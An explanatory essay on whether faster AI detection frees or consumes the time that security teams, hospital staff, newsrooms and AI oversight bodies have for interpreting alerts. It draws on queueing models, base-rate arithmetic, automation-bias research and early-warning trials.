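# Faster AI Detection and the Time Organisations Have to Deliberate

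## Sensing, interpretation and the two predictions

Many organisations put much of their effort into detecting events. Hospitals watch patients for signs of collapse, security teams watch computer networks for intruders, and news agencies watch companies and markets for news worth reporting. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes detection faster and lets it cover far more than human staff could. People still have to interpret most of the signals and decide what to do, and their working hours have not increased. Faster detection could give them more time to think about each case, or it could bring more cases and leave less time for each. Researchers who study automation debated this question long before the current generation of AI. It now matters to the companies and public bodies that oversee advanced AI, which also depend on automatic monitoring.

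### One alert from start to finish

On 19 November 2025 a university's detection system raised an alert about encrypted traffic between a campus computer and an outside address. The traffic matched a rule for a known "backdoor", a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how their AI agent (a language model that can operate other software) investigated the alert. The agent pulled the network logs for the two addresses and looked up the outside domain on VirusTotal, a service that pools results from many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain, but none flagged the numerical address behind it. Two more searches led to one machine inside the network, and a staff and student directory gave the owner's name. The agent then drafted a report for a human analyst, which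 described the machine as probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the outside address.

Noticing that something may need attention is *sensing*, which includes collecting the signal and raising the alert. Software did all of it here. *Triage* is the quick first sorting of alerts into those to drop, those to hold and those to examine. Then comes *interpretation*: working out what the alert means, whether it is real and how much it matters. The lookups belong to interpretation, and so does the judgement that 17 warnings outweigh a clean numerical address. Somebody must also decide whether this evidence justifies cutting a person's computer off the network, and interpretation together with that decision makes up *deliberation*. Isolating the machine would be the *response*. (Security staff often use "triage" for everything an entry-level analyst does before closing an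 alert or passing it up, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does. The narrower sense applies here.)

Interpretation can reverse what sensing suggests. Another alert at the same university warned of an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent accepted the warning and again advised isolation. An analyst then told it to read the traffic itself. The traffic was a request for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. Sometimes the deciding fact is not in any database. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a longer study at a university security centre, describes 15 alerts about one kind of network tunnel that the agent had marked "uncertain" and analysts closed as harmless. Students there run their own devices, and the analysts knew it was normal for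 them to set up tunnels.

An organisation's *time budget* is the number of staff hours it has in a period and how it divides them among sensing, triage, interpretation and response. Interpretation has a mechanical part and a thinking part. Two of the researchers in the longer study worked shifts as analysts and saw that they spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, while judgement took "a small fraction of the elapsed time". Their agent took over the mechanical part. In the earlier test, the researchers worked through eight tickets (a ticket is an alert's case file) twice, taking 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent. First attempts make a fairer comparison, because a ticket is easier the second time. They took about 16 minutes per ticket by hand and 10 with the agent. These figures are rough, because each covers only four tickets and the people timing the work had built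 the agent.

### Three places where people wait for signals

A *security operations centre* (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its sensors are programs that compare network traffic, logins and files with rules, and a central system collects the results. Analysts usually work in three tiers, as *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes. Tier 1, often junior staff, makes the first pass and closes or escalates each alert; tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts; tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no rule has caught. The centre in the longer university study had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. Very few alerts come from real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026),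 a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

In an intensive care unit, each patient is connected to a monitor that records heart rhythm, blood pressure, blood oxygen and breathing, and sounds an alarm when a value crosses a limit. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all of this data for 461 adults, and nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms by hand. Staff are present around the clock, and nurses usually check the alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites averages of 950 to 987 alarm events a day. Wearable sensors now extend this kind of monitoring to other hospital patients.

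Newsrooms use "alert" the other way round, for a short headline sent to clients. Reuters has 250 to 300 journalists publishing around 100,000 business alerts a month, according to its editor Chris Peters in WAN-IFRA's *From lab to newsroom* (2025). That is roughly 330 to 400 per journalist, although software can issue the routine ones. Sensing here means spotting the news. Nieman Lab describes a Reuters tool that scans social media for events while the first reports are still coming in. Another Reuters tool, Fact Genie, processes a whole press release in under five seconds and proposes headlines for a journalist to check. The Associated Press (AP) went further in 2014 and automated entire stories. Software turns a firm's quarterly results, supplied by a data company, into 150 to 300 words using a template that AP helped to write.

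An *oversight body* is a company review team, auditor, regulator or government institute that checks advanced AI systems or their developers. Its staff read test results, incident reports and alerts from automatic monitors, and decide which ones require a halt, a fix or no action.

### Reallocation and tempo

For example, a student analyst who works 15 hours a week and needs 16 minutes per ticket can handle 56 tickets a week. If an agent cuts the time to 10 minutes per ticket, the same 56 tickets take a little over nine hours, which frees more than five and a half hours.

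Under the *reallocation* prediction, the hours AI saves on sensing go to interpretation, or to judgement where AI also gathers the evidence, as in the university centre. The analyst still handles 56 tickets and thinks harder about the odd ones. Under the *tempo* prediction, the saved hours are absorbed by a higher tempo, meaning that more demands arrive per period and each needs an answer sooner. The analyst's queue grows to 90 tickets, which uses up the saved hours. By then the queue has passed the *break-even growth*, the factor by which alerts can multiply before each gets less interpretation than it used to. Real organisations can fall anywhere between the two outcomes, and the saved hours may also leave the budget if managers cut staff.

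Managers tend to state the first prediction when they introduce a tool. In Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, an interview about AP's automation of its earnings stories, managing editor Lou Ferrara said the technology would free journalists "to do more journalism and less data processing", with no job losses. In the same announcement, AP promised customers up to 4,400 stories a quarter instead of about 300. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, makes a similar case in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists and its customers ahead*, saying that the time AI saves "creates space for higher-value work". Both companies were describing their own products. A security analyst in the longer university study, who had less commercial interest in the tool, told the researchers that the agent "makes time for going more in depth on the ticket".

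The classic statement of the tempo prediction is the "law of stretched systems" in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002). It holds that organisations run at capacity and use any improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". The evidence is observational, from fields such as aviation and health care. According to a review of the 1991 Gulf War, for example, commanders took equipment meant to ease the burden on its operators and used it to ask more of them. Leaders can do this without ill will, because they are under pressure and use the slack they see. A weakness of the law is that it specifies no quantity, so nearly any busy team seems to confirm it. For current AI tools, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) reports higher productivity along with mental fatigue and unsustainable hours, based on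 following 200 employees of an American technology company from April to December 2025. Willison (2026) quotes its account of workers keeping several threads going at once because AI could run some of them in the background.

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon stated the condition that separates the two outcomes, in a passage that Little reproduces in *Information and Attention*. A new information system lowers the demand on everybody else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. The university's agent seems to meet this condition, since it reads logs from half a dozen systems and hands back one report. A sensor that raises alerts about things nobody used to watch does not, however accurate it is. AP's stories fall in between. Editors checked every story at first, and only the planned move to spot checks would let output grow tenfold without taking up the staff's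 attention.

### Three quantities that come apart

People who argue over the two predictions often cite different measurements as if they were the same. *Minutes of interpretation per item* is the time a person spends working out what one alert means. *Share of staff time* is the fraction of working hours that staff spend on interpretation. *Time allowed* is the interval before an answer is due.

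| Quantity | Reallocation predicts | Tempo predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of interpretation per item | A rise | No change, or a fall |
| Share of staff time spent on interpretation | A rise | Nothing definite; it can rise too |
| Time allowed before an answer is due | Long enough to use the extra minutes | A fall |

A hypothetical team shows how they can diverge. It has 100 staff hours a week and spends 50 watching feeds, 30 interpreting 200 items at nine minutes each, and 20 on triage and response. AI then cuts the watching to five hours and finds 800 items, so the team spends 60 hours on interpretation and 35 on triage and response. The share of time spent on interpretation has doubled, and a manager could truthfully report that staff now spend most of the week thinking. But each item gets only four and a half minutes, half of what it got before. If clients also want answers within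 the hour instead of by the next day, the time allowed has fallen as well.

Of the three, minutes per item is the best indicator of the quality of the work. In Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of items multiplied by the staff time each needs at the required depth must not exceed *review capacity*, the staff time available per period for examining items at that depth. Otherwise, some items go unread or all of them get a shallower reading. The model is theoretical and its numbers are assumptions, but there is evidence of shallower reading from patent offices. After promotions that cut their hours per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were on average less likely to be valid.

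Measurements from real workplaces often cover only one of the relevant quantities. AP's earnings project freed about 20% of the staff time that had gone into those reports while output rose tenfold, White reported some months later in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. That figure doesn't show how long a journalist now spends interpreting one company's results. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that helps nurses sort alarms. The median response time for alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes, but the time nurses spent with patients did not change significantly.

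Time allowed needs the most care, because outsiders often set it. Criminal groups that break into networks commonly pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), based on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the median time before that hand-off at more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The vendor CrowdStrike (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminals to spread beyond the first machine. Yet Mandiant's median for how long intruders stay undetected rose from 11 days to 14, and it was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities. One SOC may therefore have seconds to act on one alert and face months of searching on another. Attackers sped up for reasons of their own, such as preparing the second group's software in advance, so the 22-second figure is poor evidence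 that defenders' better sensing raised the tempo.

The causation is easier to see in news, where each agency's speed sets the next one's deadline. Reuters aims to publish key alerts within 30 seconds of a press release. Fact Genie reads the release in five seconds, which leaves a journalist about 25. Roush (2026) cites a report that some financial alerts now go out in six to eight seconds, which leaves hardly any time for a person to be involved. On a hospital ward, by contrast, faster detection can give people more time. If a monitor detects a patient's decline an hour sooner, the doctor has an extra hour, provided someone looks at the monitor.

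### Overload from noise and overload from real findings

A *non-actionable alarm* is one that needs no intervention, either because it is false or because it is true but unimportant. A typical example of the second kind is an alarm for a brief dip in blood oxygen that corrects itself within seconds. An international standard for medical alarms defines actionable alarms by the need for intervention, and *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms meet that definition. Better measurement would not remove all the others. One study cited in the paper on nurses' coping strategies classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and only 15.3% as false, so many alarms that need no action must be true.

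*Alert fatigue* is a slower or weaker response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. It could arise because staff lack the time and attention to pick out the useful alerts (cognitive overload), or because they get used to the signal and stop reacting (desensitisation). *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who had received over 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. Each additional reminder per patient visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. A higher proportion of repeats for the same patient lowered it further, while the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily, which counts against desensitisation, although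 that test covered only six reminders. The results favour overload, with the reservation that ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision. If they hold elsewhere, removing repeats should help more than redesigning the signal.

New sensing can quickly add to this kind of load, as wearable monitors show. Of 48 studies of their alerts in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 found positive ones. Some staff switched alarms off.

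A team can also be overwhelmed by findings that are all correct. Suppose a detector never raised a false alarm and found ten times as many failing patients or genuine break-ins. Staff would have to respond to every finding, which would leave them fewer hours for interpretation. Naito makes the general point that a more accurate system does not reduce the work of responding, because that work grows with the number of findings people accept as real. Filtering and better accuracy relieve overload from noise, but they do not relieve overload from real findings and can make it worse. An organisation overloaded with real findings needs more people, faster ways to respond, or a rule for which true findings it will leave alone.

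## What the mathematics of queues and rare events predicts

A team is overloaded, whether by noise or by real findings, when the work exceeds its review capacity. Naito writes the condition for avoiding this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L the staff time each one needs and C the review capacity. When V × L exceeds C, staff can do only the fraction C / (V × L) of the work, and they miss more errors. Managers may not notice, because they learn only of the errors that reviewers catch.

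### How much growth the saved time can absorb

A hypothetical security team has ten analysts, each with six hours a day for alerts, or 3,600 minutes in total. The team receives 150 alerts a day. For each alert, an analyst spends 12 minutes gathering logs and records, which counts as sensing here, and 6 minutes interpreting them. Some of the gathering could instead count as the mechanical part of interpretation, but the arithmetic would be the same. The work takes 2,700 minutes a day, so *utilisation*, the share of review capacity in use, is 75%.

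AI then cuts the gathering to 2 minutes. If volume stays at 150 and the analysts use all their hours, each alert can get 24 minutes, 22 of them for interpretation. If volume rises to 600, each alert can get only 6 minutes, which leaves 4 for interpretation, a third less than before AI.

The break-even growth lies between these cases. Suppose the team keeps spending 2,700 minutes a day. An alert used to take 18 minutes, and with the same 6 minutes of interpretation it now takes 8. The same hours therefore cover 18/8 = 2.25 times as many alerts, or about 337 a day. In general:

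break-even growth = (old sensing time + interpretation time) / (new sensing time + interpretation time)

Faster sensing can raise break-even growth only so far, because interpretation time stays in the denominator. Even if gathering took no time, break-even growth would be 18/6 = 3. The limit is lower for jobs that were already mostly interpretation. With 6 minutes of gathering and 12 of interpretation, it is 18/12 = 1.5. The rough timings from the university security centre, 16 minutes per ticket by hand and 10 with the agent, give a break-even growth of 1.6.

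| Alerts a day | Minutes of interpretation per alert, team works 2,700 minutes | Minutes of interpretation per alert, team works 3,600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 22 |
| 300 | 7 | 10 |
| 337 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 450 | 4 | 6 |
| 600 | 2.5 | 4 |

The formula assumes that the AI's work needs no correction. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of what language models cost and save in a SOC. When the AI is right, the analyst needs only a fraction of the old time, including the time to prompt it and check its answer. When it is wrong, the analyst does the whole task by hand and incurs a further penalty. As an illustration, suppose the AI is right nine times in ten, and a task takes half the old time when it is right and 120% of the old time when it is wrong. The average is then 57% of the old time, and break-even growth is 1.75 instead of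 2. If the AI is right only seven times in ten, break-even growth is 1.4. In the paper's simulations, which used its own inputs, most set-ups lost money, and the profitable ones relied on accurate models.

Herbert Simon offered a reason why an organisation would let volume run past break-even in a 1971 talk, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He compared information, which uses up attention, to his neighbours' pair of rabbits, which bred until the neighbourhood was short of lettuce. He said that "most of the cost of information is the cost incurred by the recipient". In the example, an engineer who switches on a new detection rule that adds 100 alerts a day spends almost nothing, while the analysts spend 800 minutes a day on the alerts, more than two people's working time. As long as the engineer's budget doesn't include those minutes,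 adding rules looks cheap. In the quoted passages, Simon names two ways for a system to save attention. It can store information that others would otherwise have to take in, or turn it into something that takes fewer hours to read.

### Why delay grows before the hours run out

A team can't plan to use all 3,600 minutes, because alerts arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one analyst who handles alerts in order. Alerts arrive at random, and the time each one takes is random too. (Technically, the gaps between arrivals and the handling times both follow exponential distributions.)

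Let S be the average working time per alert and T the average time from an alert's arrival to its completion. A new alert needs S minutes of work itself, and it must also wait S minutes for each alert already there. The average number already there equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, a basic theorem about queues. So T = S + S × arrival rate × T. But S × arrival rate is just the utilisation, which gives:

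total time = working time per item / (1 − utilisation)

At 75% utilisation an alert takes four times its working time to complete. At 90% it takes ten times, at 95% twenty times and at 99% a hundred times.

Suppose each of the ten analysts has a separate queue of 15 alerts a day. Before AI, an alert needs 18 minutes of work and is finished 72 minutes after it arrives. With AI, if volume stays the same and analysts still spend 6 minutes interpreting each alert, utilisation falls to 33% and an alert is finished in 12 minutes. If they instead spend the saved time on interpretation, they can give each alert 16 minutes and still finish it in 72. If they aim for 22 minutes, utilisation reaches 100% and, because alerts arrive at random, the backlog grows without limit. Even at 95% utilisation, which allows almost 21 minutes of interpretation, an alert takes more than seven and a half hours to finish,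 longer than the six hours an analyst spends on alerts each day.

Growth in alert volume does not immediately cancel the time saved. At 337 alerts a day, the team spends 6 minutes interpreting each alert, as before, and finishes it in 32 minutes instead of 72. But at 427 alerts a day, utilisation is 95% and the wait is 160 minutes.

Ten analysts who share one queue do much better, because an alert waits only when all ten are busy. The standard formula for a shared queue gives a total time of 1.1 times the working time at 75% utilisation and 2.7 times at 95%. At 99% it is still more than ten times, so sharing moves the steep rise closer to full load but does not remove it.

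### How a backlog can turn into a collapse

These formulas assume that people work at the same speed however long the queue gets. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, assumed instead that a backlog changes how well people work. They built a simulation from case studies of disasters, including the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people after a series of small interruptions to the crews' routines. In their model, an interruption is an unexpected event that stops people from finishing what they had planned. Interruptions cause stress until somebody resolves them correctly. The model follows the Yerkes-Dodson law, under which moderate stress improves performance and high stress damages it.

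This produces two opposite feedback loops. While stress is moderate, a growing backlog makes people work faster, which shrinks the backlog. Once stress passes the peak of the curve, a growing backlog makes people work more slowly, which makes it grow further. In one test, Rudolph and Repenning doubled the arrival rate of interruptions for one minute, and the simulated organisation recovered. When they raised the rate by 120% for one minute, it collapsed long after arrivals had returned to normal. An ordinary queue with spare capacity would have cleared either surge.

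Uneven arrivals matter more in this model than in the ordinary queue. In a run with the same average number of interruptions but twice the variation, a cluster of arrivals after about an hour pushed the system past its tipping point. The busier the organisation already is, the smaller the cluster needed to do this, and at maximum output any extra interruption is enough. The slack that faster sensing creates therefore protects the organisation even when nobody uses it for interpretation. A manager who fills it with new alerts loses that protection, and the loss does not show up in productivity figures.

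In the model, a team close to its tipping point can also cause the collapse by stopping to rethink the situation, because the backlog grows in the meantime. Rudolph and Repenning suggest making rules during quiet periods and following them without debate under pressure. Their example is the rule on Everest that climbers must turn back at a fixed hour, even if they have not reached the summit. They also describe a warning sign, which they had not yet tested, in which unresolved work keeps rising while output first improves and then falls. A manager who watches only output would at first see an improvement.

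How far this applies to offices is uncertain. The model covers familiar interruptions that people can't ignore and must resolve within minutes or, at most, hours. The Yerkes-Dodson law comes from experiments with mice and electric shocks, and critics doubt that it holds widely. Rudolph and Repenning answer that studies of people working under severe time pressure tend to support it. The model is therefore a plausible description of a ward or a SOC during an attack, but a poor description of a regulator that has months to read a report.

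### Why rare events produce mostly false alerts

The team's 150 alerts are not equally worth its time, and the rarer real attacks are, the fewer of the alerts will be real. Three quantities fix the proportion. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are real cases, *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that set it off. Bayes' rule combines them into the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be real:

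positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million events include 100 real cases. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of them, but also raises 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 harmless events. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alerts are therefore real. At 8 minutes per alert, staff spend 13.6 hours reviewing alerts for every real case they find.

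In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson works through the same numbers for a medical test and says the result surprised him too. People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases intuitively. Doctors do too, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of positive results are cancers. Doctors often answer 80%, which is the test's sensitivity.

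Better sensitivity barely helps. If the detector in the example caught all 100 real cases, its positive predictive value would still be about 1%, but if its false-alarm rate fell to 1 in 10,000, about half of its alerts would be real. Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. He thought operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts were false. He based this on studies of power stations, ships and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records while the number of intrusions grows more slowly.

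That expectation matters for AI sensing, which makes it cheap to watch everything. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of 10,000 essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, the share falls to 16%. The share of correct flags falls in the same way when a security team extends a detector from a handful of suspicious machines to every machine, even though the detector hasn't changed. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates 12.7% as a justifiable false-positive rate for screening air passengers in the European Union. At that rate, officials would need the capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day.

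Further evidence can make a weak alert convincing. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first, makes independent mistakes and also raises an alarm, the chance that the case is real rises from 1% to about 50%. An alarm from a third such detector raises it to 99%. Interpreting an alert often means looking for this kind of evidence, as when the university's agent checked an outside address against 95 security products. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, in which case a second alarm adds little.

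Waiting is another way to collect evidence, and it takes time instead of labour. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. Such a policy helps only if the intruder is slow enough. Where attackers hand over their access within seconds, a team has to decide on the 1% alert without waiting or automate the decision.

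### Why people check less when errors are rare

Just as frequent false alarms teach staff to dismiss alerts, mostly correct AI verdicts teach them to approve whatever the AI proposes. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it can develop when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer spends 6 minutes checking each verdict of an AI agent that sorts alerts. If 1 verdict in 20 is wrong, the reviewer finds an error about every two hours. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 100 hours, or nearly 17 working days on the team's schedule. Few people stay careful for that long without finding an error. Research that Naito cites has also found that people searching for rare targets miss a disproportionate share of them.

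Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that each smooth interaction raises people's reliance on the system, while serious failures are too rare to bring it back down. They call the growing gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt" and expect it to become visible first in a case with serious consequences. They offer this as a framework and do not measure the gap.

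Reduced checking is not always a bias, though. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles randomly arriving tasks by hand or with AI, whose drafts a person may check. When reviewers' attention becomes scarce, the best policy in the model is to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and to spend less effort even on those that still look risky. An overloaded reviewer who skims may therefore be acting sensibly, and training that reviewer to be more vigilant would only lengthen the queue. A fall in load distinguishes the two explanations, because a rational reviewer then goes back to checking more and a reviewer with automation bias does not.

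Overall accuracy hides missed attacks when attacks are rare. In the large security operation where only about 0.01% of alerts came from a true attack, an agent that closed every alert as harmless would be right about 99.99% of the time and would miss every attack. Higher volume can also cancel out gains in accuracy. In Naito's example, better screening halves an agency's mistakes per application, but developers using AI submit three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

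### When volume grows every year

Break-even growth is a one-time allowance that steady growth in load eventually uses up. Naito's central result is that load growing at a compound rate, such as 30% a year, eventually exceeds capacity that grows by a fixed amount, as when an institution hires the same number of reviewers every year. This happens however much slack there was at the start, and extra capacity delays it only logarithmically. If capacity is otherwise fixed, multiplying it by k delays the overload by ln(k) / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years.

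The ten analysts start at 75% utilisation, so if alerts grow 30% a year, they run out of hours after 1.1 years. Hiring one more analyst every year extends this to 1.7 years. Using AI to cut the work per alert from 18 minutes to 8 extends it to 4.2 years, because alerts take 3.1 years to grow by the factor of 2.25 that cancels the saving. If growth also slowed to 15% a year, the team with AI would last 7.9 years.

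This is why Naito proposes to limit the flow of work instead of only adding reviewers. His scheme, Flow-by-Flow, is meant for institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and journals. The institution fixes the hours it will spend on review, say 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over. Software estimates how much reviewing a submission will need by counting things such as pages, claims and references. Submitters must spend verified personal time on each submission that scores above a threshold or exceeds the number allowed. In his illustration, this means waiting in an office for two hours, or sixteen for a submission with eight times the threshold score. Nobody judges the content at this stage, because an AI judge would introduce its own errors and a human one would use up the hours the scheme is meant to protect.

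The cap protects the reviewers but not the people waiting for an answer, because the share of demand that the institution admits must fall towards zero if demand keeps compounding. In Naito's simulations, the median year in which load exceeds capacity moves from year 5 to year 8. By year 10, half of the demand is still beyond capacity, compared with 82% if the institution only strengthens its review. The advantage mostly disappears if submitters learn to game the score within about six years, which seems likely now that language models can rewrite a document to fit almost any limit. Naito drew all these results from assumed ranges and calls the inequality itself "an uncalibrated hypothesis", so they are not forecasts.

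Only part of the scheme suits alerts. Waiting deters people because they lose time, but it doesn't deter a sensor. A SOC could still fix the hours it will spend on review and set its detection thresholds to match. It would then openly decide to leave some alerts unexamined instead of glancing at all of them. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls the caseload, and adding or equipping reviewers may be enough.

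### The two numbers the models take as given

All of these results depend on how volume responds when sensing takes less time, and the models don't determine this. Casoria and colleagues give their SOC 1,000 alerts a day with and without AI. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, interruptions come from outside at a rate set by the modellers, and Naito assumes a range of growth rates. The response could be described by an exponent e, where speeding up the work by a factor of 2.25 multiplies volume by 2.25 to the power e. If e is 0, volume doesn't change, and all the time saved is available for interpretation. If e is 1, new alerts use up exactly the time saved. If e is above 1, each alert gets less interpretation than before. The rise from 150 alerts to 600 corresponds to an e of about 1.7.

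Some increases in volume follow almost automatically from better detection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI that flags payment errors in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, and holds the share of correct flags at 80%. For every 100 detectable errors, a system that catches 60 produces 75 flags, and one that catches all of them produces 125. Other increases depend on people's choices, such as whether a hospital adds monitors or researchers point AI at more software and report more flaws. Naito cites a jump in submissions to the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The increase exceeds the break-even growth in the example, but it covers a single month and concerns easier writing rather than easier detection.

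The models also leave open whether AI shortens interpretation. If it cut the 6 minutes to 2, break-even growth would be 18/4 = 4.5, and the ceiling of 3 would no longer apply. An analyst might judge as carefully in two minutes with a good summary as in six with raw logs, or might only glance at the machine's conclusion. Casoria and colleagues assume that triage takes 20% of an analyst's effort, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. If AI did all the triage and documentation, volume could then double at most, and any further gain would require shorter analysis. They also cite a randomised trial in which analysts with AI worked 22 to 26% faster. That implies a break-even growth of between 1.2 and 1.35, far below the example's 2.25, and the result does not show whether the analysts saved time on gathering or on judgement.

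## Trials and controlled tests in hospitals and security teams

The models do not determine how much work faster sensing brings or what staff do with the hours it saves. A controlled trial measures a tool's effect by comparing teams that have it with teams that don't. The largest of these trials took place in hospitals and tested *early-warning systems*, which use a patient's records to estimate the risk of deterioration and alert somebody when it is high. Most of these trials count deaths. Fewer deaths mean that the whole process from sensing to response worked better, but the reason could be earlier notice, more careful interpretation or quicker treatment. It therefore matters who read the alerts and what other work they had.

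### Alerts for nurses who have no patients of their own

Between August 2016 and early 2019, Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care group, introduced an early-warning system in stages at 19 hospitals in northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients at hospitals that had the system with patients treated before their hospital got it. Every hour the software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, and it raised an alert at 8%. This threshold kept alerts to about one new one a day for every 35 patients, but the model caught only 49% of the patients who went on to deteriorate. Somebody also had to interpret the alerts, because a patient just at the threshold still had about an 11 in 12 chance of neither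 event happening in the next 12 hours.

To limit alert fatigue, Kaiser's software sent its alerts to specially trained remote nurses instead of ward staff. These nurses read the patient's chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the patient's doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. Hospitals kept rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock and gave them no regular patients. Because the software made predictions 12 hours ahead, staff did not have to respond to an alert immediately.

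Among patients who crossed the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the system was running, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimated the adjusted difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for about every 26 flagged patients.

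The study was large, with 43,949 flagged hospital stays, but only partly randomised. The order of the first three hospitals was random, but logistics decided the order of the other 16. The researchers could not establish when clinicians acted after an alert or what they did, and the records showed no clear change in how often staff measured vital signs or which treatments they gave. Deaths fell, but the researchers concede that a broader change in hospital culture might explain this. The study did not measure anyone's interpretation time.

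Extra attention to flagged patients could leave less for everybody else on the ward, and the study checked for this. Patients who never triggered an alert were no more likely to die than before (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). Their rate of discharge was about 2% lower, which might be a small drawback of the programme. Kaiser provided the hours for interpretation by employing people for the job, not by using time that faster sensing had freed, and it could spread the remote nurses over 21 hospitals. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could afford the arrangement.

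### Alerts for the patient's own nurses and doctors

The SCREEN trial tested alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia without a separate team. The alerts came from a fixed rule, not machine learning. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial had a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every ward starts without the alerts and wards switch them on in random order. The 45 wards switched over in groups of five, one group every two months. Until a ward's turn came, the software calculated the alerts but hid them. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge of the ward and the medical team, and both the bedside nurse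 and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

The trial of electronic sepsis screening included about 60,000 adults, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists the possible side effects as overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy, more infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile* and more emergency calls for patients who seemed to have collapsed.

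In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality*, a sceptical physician describes having expected any screening tool to catch more cases than a well-trained doctor but to be wrong more often, leading to more antibiotics, specialists and intensive care with no benefit to patients. The lower death rate counts against the prediction of no benefit, but the extra treatment fits the rest, and it adds work for the same nurses and doctors.

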